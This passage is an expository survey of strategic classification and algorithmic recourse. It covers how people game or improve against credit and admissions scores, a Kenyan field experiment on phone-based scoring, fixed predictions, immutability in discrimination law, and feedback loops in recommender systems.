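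Chen and colleagues divide mutable features into improvable ones, such as education, which affect the true outcome, and manipulable ones, which don't. Gaming is usually cheaper. In their model, approval is worth 2 units of effort. Suppose a job applicant is 3 points short of passing a coding test, and a point costs her 1 unit if she learns to code better and half a unit if she memorises answers. Learning alone would cost 3 units, so she wouldn't do it, while memorising alone would cost 1.5. The model assumes that splitting the effort is cheaper still:

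cost = 3 / √(1/1² + 1/0.5²) ≈ 1.34

At this level of effort, she gains 2.4 points by memorising and only 0.6 by learning. An employer who hired her because she passed would be hiring someone whose skill had improved by only a fifth as much as her score.

The employer could drop every feature that people can game. Chen and colleagues prove that this is necessary to rule out gaming completely, but it discards features that can still help to predict the outcome. They propose training a model on two goals. One is to classify people correctly even after they have gamed whatever they can, and the other is to approve people who have made all the real improvements that are worth their while. The designer chooses how much weight to give the second goal. With no weight on it, the model only discourages gaming, and with too much, the model approves everybody.

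The method requires the designer to know which features are improvable, and ordinary records can't show this. Students from homes with many books might do better because the books help them, or because their parents are well educated and also own books. The correlation could be the same in both cases, but buying books would help only in the first. Finding out which is true requires causal evidence, such as an experiment that gives books to randomly chosen families. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Miller and others that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a difficult causal inference problem.

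Chen and colleagues treat a feature as manipulable when its effect is unknown. This is a cautious choice for the institution, but it can hurt applicants. If a bank ignores a budgeting course because nobody has tested whether it helps people repay, borrowers have less reason to take a course that might help them.

### When a group stops investing

A rule can also discourage people from improving at all. In a model that the economists Coate and Loury introduced in 1993 to study the long-run effects of affirmative action, people decide whether to become qualified by comparing the cost with the expected benefit. Suppose a university place is worth £40,000 to a student, and studying hard would raise her chance of admission from 10% to 60%. Studying hard is then worth £20,000 to her. If it raises her chance only from 5% to 30% under a stricter rule, it is worth £10,000, and students for whom it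 costs between £10,000 and £20,000 will stop doing it.

Liu, Wilson and colleagues extended this model to machine learning in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (2020). An article from Microsoft Research illustrates their work with the example of a university that admits students by their scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. Qualified students score above 1200 in one group and above 1500 in the other. The university begins with a single threshold of 1400.

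1. Students in the first group could become qualified and still score below 1400, so fewer of them invest in their education.
2. The next year, there are fewer qualified applicants with scores between 1200 and 1500.
3. Applicants just above the threshold are now more often unqualified, so the university raises it to 1500.
4. The first group has even less reason to invest.

Unlike a bank with selective labels, the university could test every applicant perfectly and still find that fewer of the first group are qualified, because its own rule caused the difference.

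The trouble arises partly because no single threshold is best for both groups. Liu, Wilson and colleagues find that in such cases several rules tend to be stable, each favouring a different group, and every stable outcome leaves some group with a lower rate of qualification. Also, if no rule can identify qualified people without error, the best rule depends on how many people in each group are qualified. A group that starts behind may therefore face a stricter rule, which gives its members less reason to catch up.

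Separate thresholds would solve the problem in the SAT example if scores perfectly separated qualified from unqualified students within each group. The university could use 1200 for one group and 1500 for the other, and students in both would know that they would get in if they became qualified. But when errors are unavoidable, separate rules can hurt a group that starts with few qualified members. A rule fitted to that group alone can keep its share of qualified members low, whereas a shared rule might have raised it over time.

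Subsidies work better when they help people become qualified than when they help them game the score. Liu, Wilson and colleagues find that lowering a disadvantaged group's cost of investment, for instance by paying tuition at a good school, raises its qualification rate in the long run whether or not a perfect rule exists. This increases the number of students a university wants to admit. But paying for SAT preparation that raises scores without teaching anything makes the score less informative, and the university may respond with a higher threshold.

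These results come from a model that its designers tested on partly simulated data. In practice, the same tutoring may teach both algebra and test-taking tricks, so a government that subsidizes tutoring may not know which it is paying for.

### What people did in Kenya

People do game rules. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of Colombia, where local officials learned the formula for benefit eligibility and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. Both cases involve false information about poverty, and neither shows how much people will change what they actually do.

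The same researchers ran an experiment in Nairobi to measure this. Many Kenyans borrow from apps that calculate a credit score from how borrowers use their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to similar scores. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners, and the app recorded over 1,000 features of their behaviour, such as how many calls they made and when.

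Each week, the app randomly assigned people to different challenges. In control weeks, they got a fixed payment and had no incentive to change their behaviour. Simple challenges paid for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used these to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Complex challenges offered up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified the person as, for example, a high earner. Only some people saw the formula the app used.

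*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports that people responded to the simple challenges. Each extra cent paid per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, though this estimate is imprecise. The number of texts was 49 times as responsive as the number of people called during working hours. Incoming calls and texts were harder to change than outgoing ones, presumably because they depend on other people.

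The response to the complex challenges was much weaker. When the formula was hidden, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, which is worse than guessing. When people could see the formula, 75.4% were. But only 16.7% of the estimated changes were both in the rewarded direction and statistically significant, so the evidence that people understood what to do is stronger than the evidence that they changed their behaviour much.

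The income challenge suggests why. Its standard formula paid about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.4 cents for each text sent. People who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts than in control weeks, though neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance. Those changes would have earned them about 15 cents, compared with an average payment of $3.34. People might try harder if a loan were at stake, particularly if a few more calls could take them over an approval threshold.

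#### A rule that expects gaming

The researchers also tested a method of designing rules that anticipate these responses. Suppose a rule uses one behaviour, x, to predict an outcome, y. If the rule gives x a weight of w, a person will shift it by w/c, where c measures how quickly the cost rises as they move away from their normal behaviour. The designer therefore chooses w and a constant a to minimise the average of

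(y − a − w(x + w/c))²

An ordinary prediction rule doesn't account for how much people raise their scores by gaming it. If gaming costs everyone the same, all scores shift by the same amount, and the designer can cancel the shift by adjusting the rule. This is why the bank could restore its accuracy by raising its threshold by 50 points when every applicant faced the same costs. People still waste money on gaming, but the predictions are no worse. Predictions get worse when some people can game the rule more easily than others, because a high score could then belong to either a good borrower or someone who was good at gaming.

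In Kenya, the person at the 90th percentile of ability to game a score found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as the person at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only about 9%, so most of the variation came from something else. A feature that is easy to game can occasionally be useful if the people who find it easy to game are the ones the institution is looking for.

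Showing people the standard formulas increased the typical prediction error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. With formulas designed to account for gaming, the error was $4.13, or 9.3% above the original $3.78. This suggests that lenders could disclose their rules without losing much accuracy. But the scores weren't very accurate to begin with, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. For the income challenge alone, the difference between the two kinds of formula could also easily have been due to chance.

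The usual alternative is to keep the rule secret and retrain it when people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this in a setting they chose because gaming matters a great deal there. The first rule had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. After retraining, the corresponding errors were 1.9 and 1,491, and the next round of retraining produced almost exactly the first rule again. A rule designed to account for gaming had a higher error on the original data, 7.3, but an error of only 6.9 in use.

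Hiring could face the same problem as AI makes application letters easier to write. Suppose an employer's software has learned that applicants with carefully tailored letters do well, because until recently only keen applicants wrote them. If some applicants now use AI to write such letters and others don't, the letter partly measures who used the tool. Retraining may eventually lead the software to ignore letters, which would hurt keen applicants who still write their own. An employer who expected this could give letters less weight from the start and rely more on a work sample completed under supervision.

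### Do people know the rule?

The basic theory assumes that people know the rule, can work out their best response and have the means to make it. The first assumption is probably the most doubtful. People in the Kenyan focus groups had trouble with decimals and complicated formulas, according to the experiment's online appendix (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*). The researchers therefore limited each formula to three features, rounded the numbers, described the rule in plain language and provided a calculator with sliders. Few real lenders offer anything as clear, and a model with hundreds of features would be much harder to explain.

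But secrecy doesn't protect a lender from everyone. Björkegren and colleagues recount a news report about a fraudster who spent several months studying an African phone lender's decisions with 30 different SIM cards. He worked out how its algorithm operated, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. Ordinary borrowers trying to look reliable wouldn't have had the time or the SIM cards. A secret rule may therefore do more to stop honest people from improving their applications than to stop determined criminals.

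People don't always respond to costs and rewards as the theory predicts, either. In Kenya, they seemed to react less when the app deducted money for a behaviour than when it paid them for one, although a perfectly calculating person would treat the two alike. Many people also copy what worked for a friend. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) discusses earlier models of imitation in which more copying meant less harm to a classifier's accuracy.

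### What happens over many rounds

Couto and colleagues drop the assumption that people know the rule. In their model, banks and borrowers try different strategies, and the ones that earn more than average become more common. A bank can be moderate or strict. Good borrowers, who would repay anyway, can leave their applications alone or spend 5 units on making them stronger. Bad borrowers can spend 1 unit on faking their application or 5 on becoming able to repay. Any borrower who gets a loan gains 50. A bank earns 10 from a loan that is repaid and loses 50 on one that isn't.

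At first, moderate banks can't detect faking. If half the borrowers are good and all the bad ones fake, a moderate bank loses an average of 20 per applicant:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20

Strict banks reject the fakers, but they also reject good borrowers who haven't strengthened their applications. More banks become strict, and good borrowers start paying the extra 5. With these numbers, every starting point the researchers tried ended with all banks strict, all good borrowers paying and all bad borrowers faking. This is the social burden from the two-move game, arising here without anyone having to calculate a best response.

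In the simplified model, bad borrowers keep paying to fake applications even though strict banks always reject them, because the borrowers have no option to do nothing. Couto and colleagues acknowledge that bad borrowers would stop faking if they had that option, though this wouldn't change the result for banks or good borrowers.

If moderate banks can spot every fake, 96% of starting points end with banks being moderate, good borrowers facing no extra burden and bad borrowers improving. Perfect detection is unrealistic, but the result shows why an institution might do more good by verifying applicants' information than by raising its standards. Recourse can also encourage improvement, though in this model good borrowers often still bear the extra burden.

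Banks that adapt faster can end up worse off. When 85% of borrowers are good and a repaid loan earns 20, some starting points lead to a state in which banks stay moderate and bad borrowers get loans by faking good applications. The share of starting points that lead there rises from 30% to 52% when banks adapt five times as fast as borrowers instead of at the same speed. Good borrowers benefit because they don't need to submit stronger applications. Zrnic and colleagues (2021) had earlier found that faster updating by the institution reduced the risk for both sides. Couto and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because their model has many competing banks while the earlier one had a single decision-maker, but they haven't tested this.

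## Features people can and cannot change

People can respond to a score only if it uses something they can change. The two-way split between mutable and immutable features is too coarse to tell us how much room they have. A borrower can't undo a missed payment, for example, but it will drop off her credit record after some years, while her place of birth will stay the same for life. A scale with five steps is more useful:

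| How the feature can change | Example | What the person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Place of birth | Nothing |
| In one direction | A degree | Earn one, but never lose it |
| Only by waiting | A missed payment | Wait, and avoid missing another |
| At a cost | Income | Work longer hours or find a better job |
| Only through other people | A neighbourhood's arrest rate | Move away, or persuade the police to patrol differently |

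Some people can change a feature that others cannot. Someone without a degree can earn one, but a graduate could not undo a degree if an employer rejected graduates as overqualified. Age is also hard to classify. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions* (Yadav, Hase and Bansal, 2021) calls it "conditionally mutable" because it can only increase, while others treat it as immutable. The direction of the rule matters to an applicant, because a penalty for being under 25 ends with time and a penalty for being over 60 does not.

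Changing one feature can also change another. If a bank wants two more years of account history, an applicant who waits for them will also be two years older, which could put her over an age limit.

### The cheapest change that works

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, turned recourse into a problem that a computer can solve. For a person with features x whom a model f has refused, the computer looks for a set of changes, a, that will

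minimise cost(a), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

A(x) is the set of changes possible for a person with features x. It excludes changes to fixed features and changes that would produce impossible values, such as half a credit card. The computer either finds the easiest change in this set that would alter the decision or proves that there isn't one, in which case the person has no recourse.

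Suppose a bank approves an applicant if

0.5 × income in $10,000s − missed payments − 2 if under 25 ≥ 1

A 25-year-old with no missed payments needs an income of $20,000, while a 23-year-old with the same payment record needs $60,000. The 23-year-old can't change her age, so she has to earn $40,000 more than the 25-year-old.

Now suppose she earns $30,000 and has missed one payment. Her score is 1.5 − 1 − 2 = −1.5, and she has several ways to reach 1:

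| When she applies again | Income she needs |
|---|---|
| Now | $80,000 |
| After the missed payment drops off, but before she turns 25 | $60,000 |
| After she turns 25, with the missed payment still on record | $40,000 |
| After both | $20,000, which she already earns |

Which of these is easiest depends on how she weighs waiting against earning more. Ustun and colleagues use percentiles to put different features on one scale. In their audits, the cost is the largest shift in any one feature. A cost of 0.25 means that the person must move at least 25 percentiles in some feature, such as from the middle of the income distribution to the top quarter.

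Measuring changes in percentiles makes their difficulty comparable, but it assumes by default that a given percentile shift is equally hard in every feature. Another formula, used to choose which advice to show people, treats changes as harder the higher someone starts. By that formula, moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income is about 13 times as hard as moving from the 5th to the 10th. High incomes are scarce, but that doesn't mean a cleaner can get a raise more easily than a lawyer.

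Yadav and colleagues don't assume that everyone finds the same changes equally hard. Their method simulates many people with different preferences, such as studying or working longer hours, and picks a set of options that is likely to include an easy one for each person. Human evaluators preferred its advice 57% of the time, against 25% for the method of Ustun and colleagues. In *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions*, Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026) represent all of a person's realistic options as a probability distribution and draw a few varied ones from it.

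The cost of recourse also depends on whose records the lender has. Ustun and colleagues trained two models on a public credit dataset. One used everybody's records, and the other left out everyone under 35 to imitate a lender that has rarely lent to young people. Both models approved 10% of applicants. For the typical young adult, the cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. Selective labels can therefore also make it harder for people to turn a denial into an approval by changing their features.

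The effort needed to reverse a decision can differ between groups even if a model ignores group membership. On a German credit dataset, Ustun and colleagues found such differences between men and women with similar predicted risks, although the model didn't use gender. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues that it violates equal opportunity if one group has to work harder than similar people in another to reverse a decision. *Equalizing Recourse across Groups* (2019) shows that developers can train models to even out how much people in different groups have to change, while keeping accuracy. But changes of equal measured size may not take equal effort, for the same reason that equal changes in percentile don't.

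### When no permitted change works

Under the example rule, a 23-year-old can always get a loan in theory, because nothing limits how much income can add to her score. Suppose the bank counts income only up to $50,000. Applicants under 25 can then score at most 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, so the bank will refuse them whatever they do. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, call this a fixed prediction.

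A model can produce fixed predictions, which people cannot change, just because it is accurate. In one example, 42 loan applicants are over 60 and have applied before. Of these, 27 wouldn't repay and 15 would, so the most accurate model refuses all 42. None of them can become younger or take back an earlier application, so the 15 who would repay have no way to get a loan.

Kothari and colleagues look for people who can't change a model's decision by listing every combination of features that a person could reach and checking whether the model would approve any of them. They include only limits that apply to everyone, such as age never falling. In a dataset of applications for home equity credit, 22% to 31% of the people a model refused had no way to change the result, depending on the type of model. The true share would be higher, since individuals also face limits of their own.

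Two of the models were about equally accurate, but 31% of the people refused by one had no recourse, compared with 22% for the other. A lender could help some applicants with almost no loss of accuracy by choosing the second. But it couldn't simply use that type of model everywhere, because on another credit dataset the type that had done worst left only 0.2% without recourse.

Many advice tools don't detect these cases. One popular tool gave impossible advice to 42% of the people refused by one of the home equity models. With only simple limits in place, recourse seemed to exist for about 99% of the people refused by another model, but 22% had none. Such advice could lead someone to spend months on an impossible goal.

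A small change to a feature can sometimes give people recourse. In a dataset of 30,000 credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues traced the lack of recourse to a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. They suggest recording whether the person has *recently* defaulted instead, which moves the feature from "not at all" to "only by waiting" on the scale.

In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) extended the test from individuals to whole groups, including people who aren't in the data yet. They divided the home equity data into 155 groups by their fixed features. Checking only the people in the training data suggested that everyone had recourse in 92% of the groups, but the actual figure was 54%. Some of the people without recourse are hypothetical combinations of features that may never occur in a real applicant,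 so the second figure is more useful as a warning than as a count of people harmed.

Their method needs only the model's formula, so outsiders can use it on public tools. They applied it to a Pennsylvania instrument that predicts reoffending from 37 features, including age and gender, and rates people as low-risk if they score under 5 points. Some groups, such as men aged 21 to 25, couldn't get a low-risk rating even when every part of their criminal history took its most favourable possible value. Lawless and colleagues also cite a UK model for allocating livers which, as they describe it, kept young patients from getting a transplant however ill they were.

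Fixed predictions can also make the data gaps caused by selective labels permanent. Kothari and colleagues connect this to the 26 million "credit invisibles" in the United States, whose creditworthiness lenders do not know.

### Advice that expires

Following advice takes time, and the bank may retrain its model in the meantime. Suppose a 30-year-old with one missed payment earns $30,000. Under the example rule she needs $40,000, so she spends a year raising her income to that level. By then the bank has retrained its model, which now subtracts 1.5 for a missed payment instead of 1. Her score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the bank refuses her again.

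The usual remedy is robust advice, which has to work under most of the models that the bank might plausibly adopt next. In this case, the advice would have been to earn $50,000, which is enough under both rules. She would have had more certainty, but would have needed to earn another $10,000.

Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that robust advice puts the whole burden on the wrong party. They prove that highly robust advice must direct people to regions of the data where approved cases clearly outnumber refused ones, and these regions mostly reflect how the majority lives. Robust advice therefore leaves people with fewer options and widens the gaps between groups. Tests on 39 datasets support this.

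A bank can usually train many models that are about equally accurate, so their alternative is to pick one that still approves the people who followed the bank's earlier advice. In the example, if a model that subtracts 1 for a missed payment is as accurate as one that subtracts 1.5, the bank can keep its word without losing accuracy. But if the economy has changed so much that no accurate model would approve her, the bank must either break its word or make a loan it expects to lose money on. An explicit promise, such as honouring the advice for twelve months, would at least tell her how long she can rely on it.

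Competition, like a new model, can make advice fail. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers cases with limited places, such as jobs, where several people may follow the same advice and compete with each other and with new applicants. Someone can then follow the advice fully and still not get a place. The paper presents a program trained to give advice that should hold for a set period, so that applicants can choose when to reapply.

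The advice can stop working because people follow it. Suppose a bank tells people to open a savings account, and they do so without becoming better at repaying. The bank's new records will show more defaults among people with savings accounts, and the next model will give the accounts less weight. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines a standard that rules this out. The retrained model must still accept everyone the old model would have accepted for following the advice, however much of the new training data comes from people who followed it.

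### Can offering recourse do harm?

The easiest way to change a decision may be bad advice. One list of actions that Ustun and colleagues generated for a 28-year-old included having one more payment that was 60 to 89 days late. The model had presumably picked up a quirk in the data, which the search for the easiest change then found. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) criticises most existing methods for considering only how an action changes the prediction, and argues that they should also consider how it changes the true outcome. Changing the prediction without improving the outcome is gaming, and here the institution itself might be recommending it.

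*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) argues that recourse can make decisions less accurate even when everyone who follows the advice really improves. Suppose a bank gains as much from a repaid loan as it loses on a default, so it approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It refuses 100 people who each have a 10% chance, about 10 of whom would have repaid. It then tells them how to qualify, and they all improve just enough to reach 50%. The bank approves them all and about 50 default, so its wrong decisions rise from about 10 to about 50.

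Fokkema and colleagues prove that recourse always increases the errors of the most accurate possible model, provided that the advice takes people just to the point where approval begins and that the two outcomes are equally likely there. In one of the paper's examples, recourse raises the error rate from about 10% to 31% if people really improve, and to 50% if they only appear to. In tests on real income and home equity data, errors rose in most cases, while results for a third dataset were too noisy to be conclusive. Nobody in these datasets had followed any advice, so the researchers simulated whether each person would repay.

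Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse isn't reliably beneficial, but a higher error rate is weak evidence of harm when people really improve. In the example with 100 applicants, the number who can repay rises from 10 to 50. The bank breaks even on the new loans, so it is no worse off than when it refused everyone. The people harmed are the 50 who default. A bank could reduce that number by giving advice that aims for an 80% chance of repaying instead of the minimum, though fewer people would manage to follow it. The case against recourse is much stronger when people only appear to improve, because 90 of the 100 would default.

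As with gaming, a lender that expects people to follow its advice can raise its standards in advance, so that the same people get loans as before. If the advice helps people improve, fewer borrowers will default, but some applicants will have to improve to get a loan they would previously have got straight away.

Olckers and Walsh (2023), in *Incentives to Offer Algorithmic Recourse*, in a version updated in September 2026, reach a similar conclusion by asking when a bank would want to offer recourse. Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4, so it normally approves anyone with at least an 80% chance of repaying. It can also ask an applicant to complete a debt-reduction programme first, which makes any loan to that person worth 0.2 units more. Of the applicants who would repay, 60% complete the programme, compared with 30% of those who wouldn't. The bank then does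 best with this policy:

| Chance of repaying | Without the programme | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Below 61% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 61% to 80% | Refuse | Offer the programme |
| 80% to 91% | Approve | Offer the programme |
| Above 91% | Approve | Approve |

People in the second row gain a chance they didn't have. Those in the third row are worse off because they must now complete a programme to get a loan the bank would otherwise have given them. People in the first row, who may need help the most, get none.

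Olckers and Walsh mention a real programme of this kind, "Path to Apple Card". Apple invites some of the people it rejects for its credit card to join, and sets them personal goals, such as paying on time and reducing debt. Apple reported in January 2024 that it had approved more than 200,000 people who completed the programme. This shows that recourse can work on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many people tried and failed, or whether Apple would have approved some participants at once if the programme hadn't existed.

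### Lock-in or gaming

An institution that chooses features for a model therefore has to weigh preventing gaming against letting people improve their results. Features that people cannot change are hard to game. If a bank scored applicants on their place of birth, they could not manipulate that feature, but those it refused could do nothing to change the decision. Features that people can change let them improve their results, but also give them a chance to game the score.

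The changes an applicant needs to make can also be harder for poor people. An applicant who has to raise her income by $40,000 will manage it more easily if she has savings to live on while she retrains. Some of the advice that Ustun and colleagues generated from the German data included finding a guarantor, which may be impossible for someone without well-off relatives. A bank could therefore truthfully say that every applicant has recourse, even if only the better-off are able to use it.

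Whether people should be able to change a prediction depends on its purpose. Kothari and colleagues want fixed predictions in content moderation, so that spammers can't get past a filter by rewording a post. In lending and hiring they want people to be able to change the result, because a permanent refusal denies them things everyone needs. Criminal justice is harder, but Ustun and colleagues suggest that a defendant should at least be able to change a prediction by clearing their criminal record, since otherwise some people would count as dangerous because of their age alone. The Pennsylvania instrument fails this test for low-risk ratings.

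The dilemma is least severe for features that people can change, that affect the true outcome and that are easy to check. Debt is a good example, because paying it off leaves the borrower with more money for future repayments, and the bank can confirm the payment with the other lender. Checking is important because Couto and colleagues found that recourse encouraged improvement, but assumed that the banks offering it could also detect cheating. Letting old records expire also helps, since nobody can fake the passing of time and it passes at the same rate for everyone. However, the bank loses some information, and a person with urgent bills may not be able to wait.

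### Why immutability matters in law

Discrimination law has long considered whether people can change the traits they are judged on. It seems especially unfair to treat people badly for something they didn't choose and can't change, such as their skin colour. Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, reviews North American and European law and finds four kinds of reason for protecting a group: immutability and choice, the trait's relevance to the decision, a history of oppression or stigma, and social recognition as a group.

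The main objection to relying on immutability is that it protects too little. People can change their religion, and a pregnancy ends, but few would want employers to be free to reject applicants for either. The test also implies that people ought to change if they can. In 2016, a US federal appeals court ruled against a Black woman who had lost a job offer because she wouldn't cut off her dreadlocks. It reasoned that federal employment law protects immutable traits, and that a hairstyle isn't one even if it is closely associated with race.

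Canada's Supreme Court took a broader view in a 1999 case about the voting rights of Indigenous people who lived off their reserves, extending protection to traits that people could change only with unacceptable harm to their identity. This test is closer to the scale than to the two-way split, because it depends on how much a change would harm a person as well as on whether the change is possible. The same concern applies to recourse, where software can find that the easiest way for someone to get a loan is to move away from her family, but the mathematics doesn't show that it would be wrong for a bank to ask this of her.

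Using immutability as the only test can also rule out features that are relevant to a decision. Poor eyesight may be beyond a person's control, but an airline has good reason to consider it when hiring pilots, so relevance has to be considered separately.

### Artificial immutability

Machine learning sorts people into groups that discrimination law wasn't written for. Wachter gives the examples of dog owners, sad teenagers and video gamers, as well as groups that have no name because a model defines them by clicks or electronic signals. The law generally protects such a group only if it corresponds to an existing protected one, which Wachter considers rare in practice. These groups also don't usually meet the traditional tests for protection. Dog owners, for example, have no history of oppression and can stop owning dogs.

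Wachter's answer is that these groups can work like immutable traits even when people could easily change the underlying behaviour. Suppose a lender scores people partly on which web browser they use. Switching browsers takes a minute, but an applicant who doesn't know that it matters has no more control over it than over her place of birth. Wachter lists five sources of this artificial immutability, which we can illustrate with online lending:

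- opacity, if applicants can't find out which features count
- vagueness, if they know that "online behaviour" counts but not what they should do differently
- instability, if the model changes before they can respond
- involuntariness and invisibility, if it uses things people do without deciding to, such as how they move a mouse
- the lack of a social concept, if no ordinary word describes the group, so its members can't recognise each other or complain together

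Unstable criteria are the legal counterpart of advice that expires. Wachter wants the law to pay more attention to whether people control the criteria used to judge them and can reach important goals in life. She also wants those criteria to be stable, transparent, empirically coherent and ethically acceptable, which she thinks AI makes practically impossible. That seems too strong as a claim about every system, since a bank could publish a short formula like the one in the example. It is more convincing for models that draw on thousands of behavioural signals.

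Replying in *AI and anti-discrimination law*, Brand (2022) places the theory in a liberal tradition based on respect for each person's rights, rather than an egalitarian one based on equal results. On the liberal view, an institution has to give reasons that are valid as well as accurate. "You use the wrong browser" might accurately explain why a loan was refused, but Brand doesn't think it would justify the refusal. Mélanie Gornet, responding alongside Brand, adds that a system could satisfy some mathematical definitions of fairness by treating everyone equally badly. She concludes that, in addition to technical measures, individuals need legal rights that rest on human judgement.

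Brand's point also shows a limit of the theory. If the lender announced its browser rule and promised to keep it for ten years, the rule would be clear, stable and easy to satisfy, but it would still be a silly reason to refuse someone a loan. The rule against applicants under 25 is equally clear, and if it is unfair, opacity is not the reason. Greater openness would also make gaming easier. Artificial immutability is therefore best understood as one of several wrongs, and a lender could avoid it and still treat people unfairly.

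### Categories that people make

So far we have assumed that each person has a true value for every feature, and asked only whether they can change it. Lu, Kay and McKee (2022), in *Subverting machines, fluctuating identities*, reject this assumption for features such as race, gender and sexuality. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who sees gender as something people do repeatedly rather than something they are, and on the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who sees identity as a continuous process of becoming. On this view, people form identities by classifying themselves and one another, and the categories shift as they do so.

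If enough people reject or reinterpret a label, its meaning changes. Lu and colleagues argue that machine learning interrupts this process, because a model keeps using the categories its developers gave it. In one of their examples, a man describes himself as heterosexual in a survey at work but looks only for relationships with men on a dating app. A system that combined the two records would treat one of them as a mistake, although he had good reasons for both answers.

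They make the same criticism of methods that are supposed to make AI fairer. To compare error rates by race, an auditor has to put everyone into a racial category. A widely used dataset on COMPAS scores has only six, including "Other". An audit like this can miss people who don't fit its categories, and it may reinforce those categories.

One objection is that discrimination also relies on crude categories. An employer can reject Black applicants without considering how each of them identifies in different settings, and an auditor can't detect this without sorting people by race. Lu and colleagues accept that we need categories. They also recognise that a more fluid picture of identity could become an excuse to collect more data about people, and they doubt that companies would use a better understanding of identity for people's benefit. They only sketch their technical alternatives.

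Their argument changes where some features belong on the scale. Yadav and colleagues follow common practice in listing race as immutable, and an applicant can't change her ancestry. But the feature in a model is a label that someone assigned to her, and other people can change that label. Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, whose work on classification Lu and colleagues cite, ask of any set of categories, "Who makes them, and who may change them?" In the Dutch benefits scandal, the benefits office made the categories and could change them. The same parent could count as Dutch in the risk model and as a dual national in the office's older records, and neither label depended on anything the parent did.

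## Recommender systems and the freedom to change one's mind

In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials wrote the labels that counted against parents. On a video or shopping site, the record consists mostly of a user's own clicks, views and ratings. Someone who is tired of crime dramas can change that record by watching something else, but people mostly click on what the site shows them. A recommender system, the software that selects items for each user, bases its selection largely on what the user clicked on before.

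### How interest can drift to an extreme

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, describe the loop with four quantities that change at every step:

- μ, the user's interest in each item, which is positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't
- θ, the system's model of that interest
- a, the items the system shows her
- c, her clicks

The model determines which items the system shows, and the user's interest determines which of them she clicks. Engineers have long studied how clicks update the model. Jiang and colleagues also let the items and clicks change her interest.

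In the simulation, the chance that a user clicks on an item is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is her interest in it, so she clicks 50% of the time when μ is 0. Suppose a click raises her interest by 0.01 and ignoring the item lowers it by 0.01. If her interest is 1, she clicks 73% of the time, and each showing raises her interest by about 0.0046 on average. If it is 2, she clicks 88% of the time, and the average rise is about 0.0076. If it is −1, her interest falls by about 0.0046 per showing on average. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to grow, and they grow faster as they get stronger.

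Jiang and colleagues call interest "degenerate" if it ends up arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove two versions of this for an item that the system never stops showing. In the weak version, interest keeps reaching new extremes but may come back in between. This requires only that interest always has some chance of rising further when it is high and of falling further when it is low. In the strong version, interest goes to an extreme and stays there. This also requires that single steps are limited in size and that interest, once far enough out, moves further out on average by at least some fixed amount.

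The strong version fails if people get bored. Someone who has watched forty baking videos in a week may want fewer, so that interest tends to fall once it is high. The weak version could still hold, but only because chance would eventually produce an extreme, which could take much longer than a human lifetime. The theorems don't establish whether repeated exposure makes real people more interested or more bored, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that we usually don't know how users' interests change.

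If interests drift in this way, the designer can mainly affect how fast they do so. A more accurate model tends to speed up the drift, because it shows people what they already like and they click on it. In the simulation, where the system showed five items at a time, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to about five items under every method except random selection. Adding randomness usually slows the drift, but it can also speed it up by helping the system find the items whose appeal grows fastest.

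Jiang and colleagues suggest continually adding new items, so that the system never has to show anyone the same one too often. This would work for individual videos. But if people's interest attaches to whole categories, such as crime dramas, the system would also have to limit how often it shows each category, since a new crime drama still exposes the viewer to the same category.

### Misreading, narrowing and shaping

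People who feel trapped by their recommendations can have three different complaints. Suppose a man has watched war films for years and now wants comedies.

| Complaint | What happens | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | His taste has changed, but the platform keeps offering war films | Letting him correct or reset his record |
| Narrowing | The platform shows so few comedies that he never finds the ones he would like | Showing him more variety |
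| Shaping | Months of war films have made him like war films more | Neither remedy would reliably undo the change |

Evidence for one complaint may be weak evidence for the others. A feed full of war films is narrow even if the viewer's taste never changes, and a varied feed could still change it. Jiang and colleagues make a similar distinction, using "filter bubble" for narrowing and "echo chamber" for shaping, although many people use the terms interchangeably.

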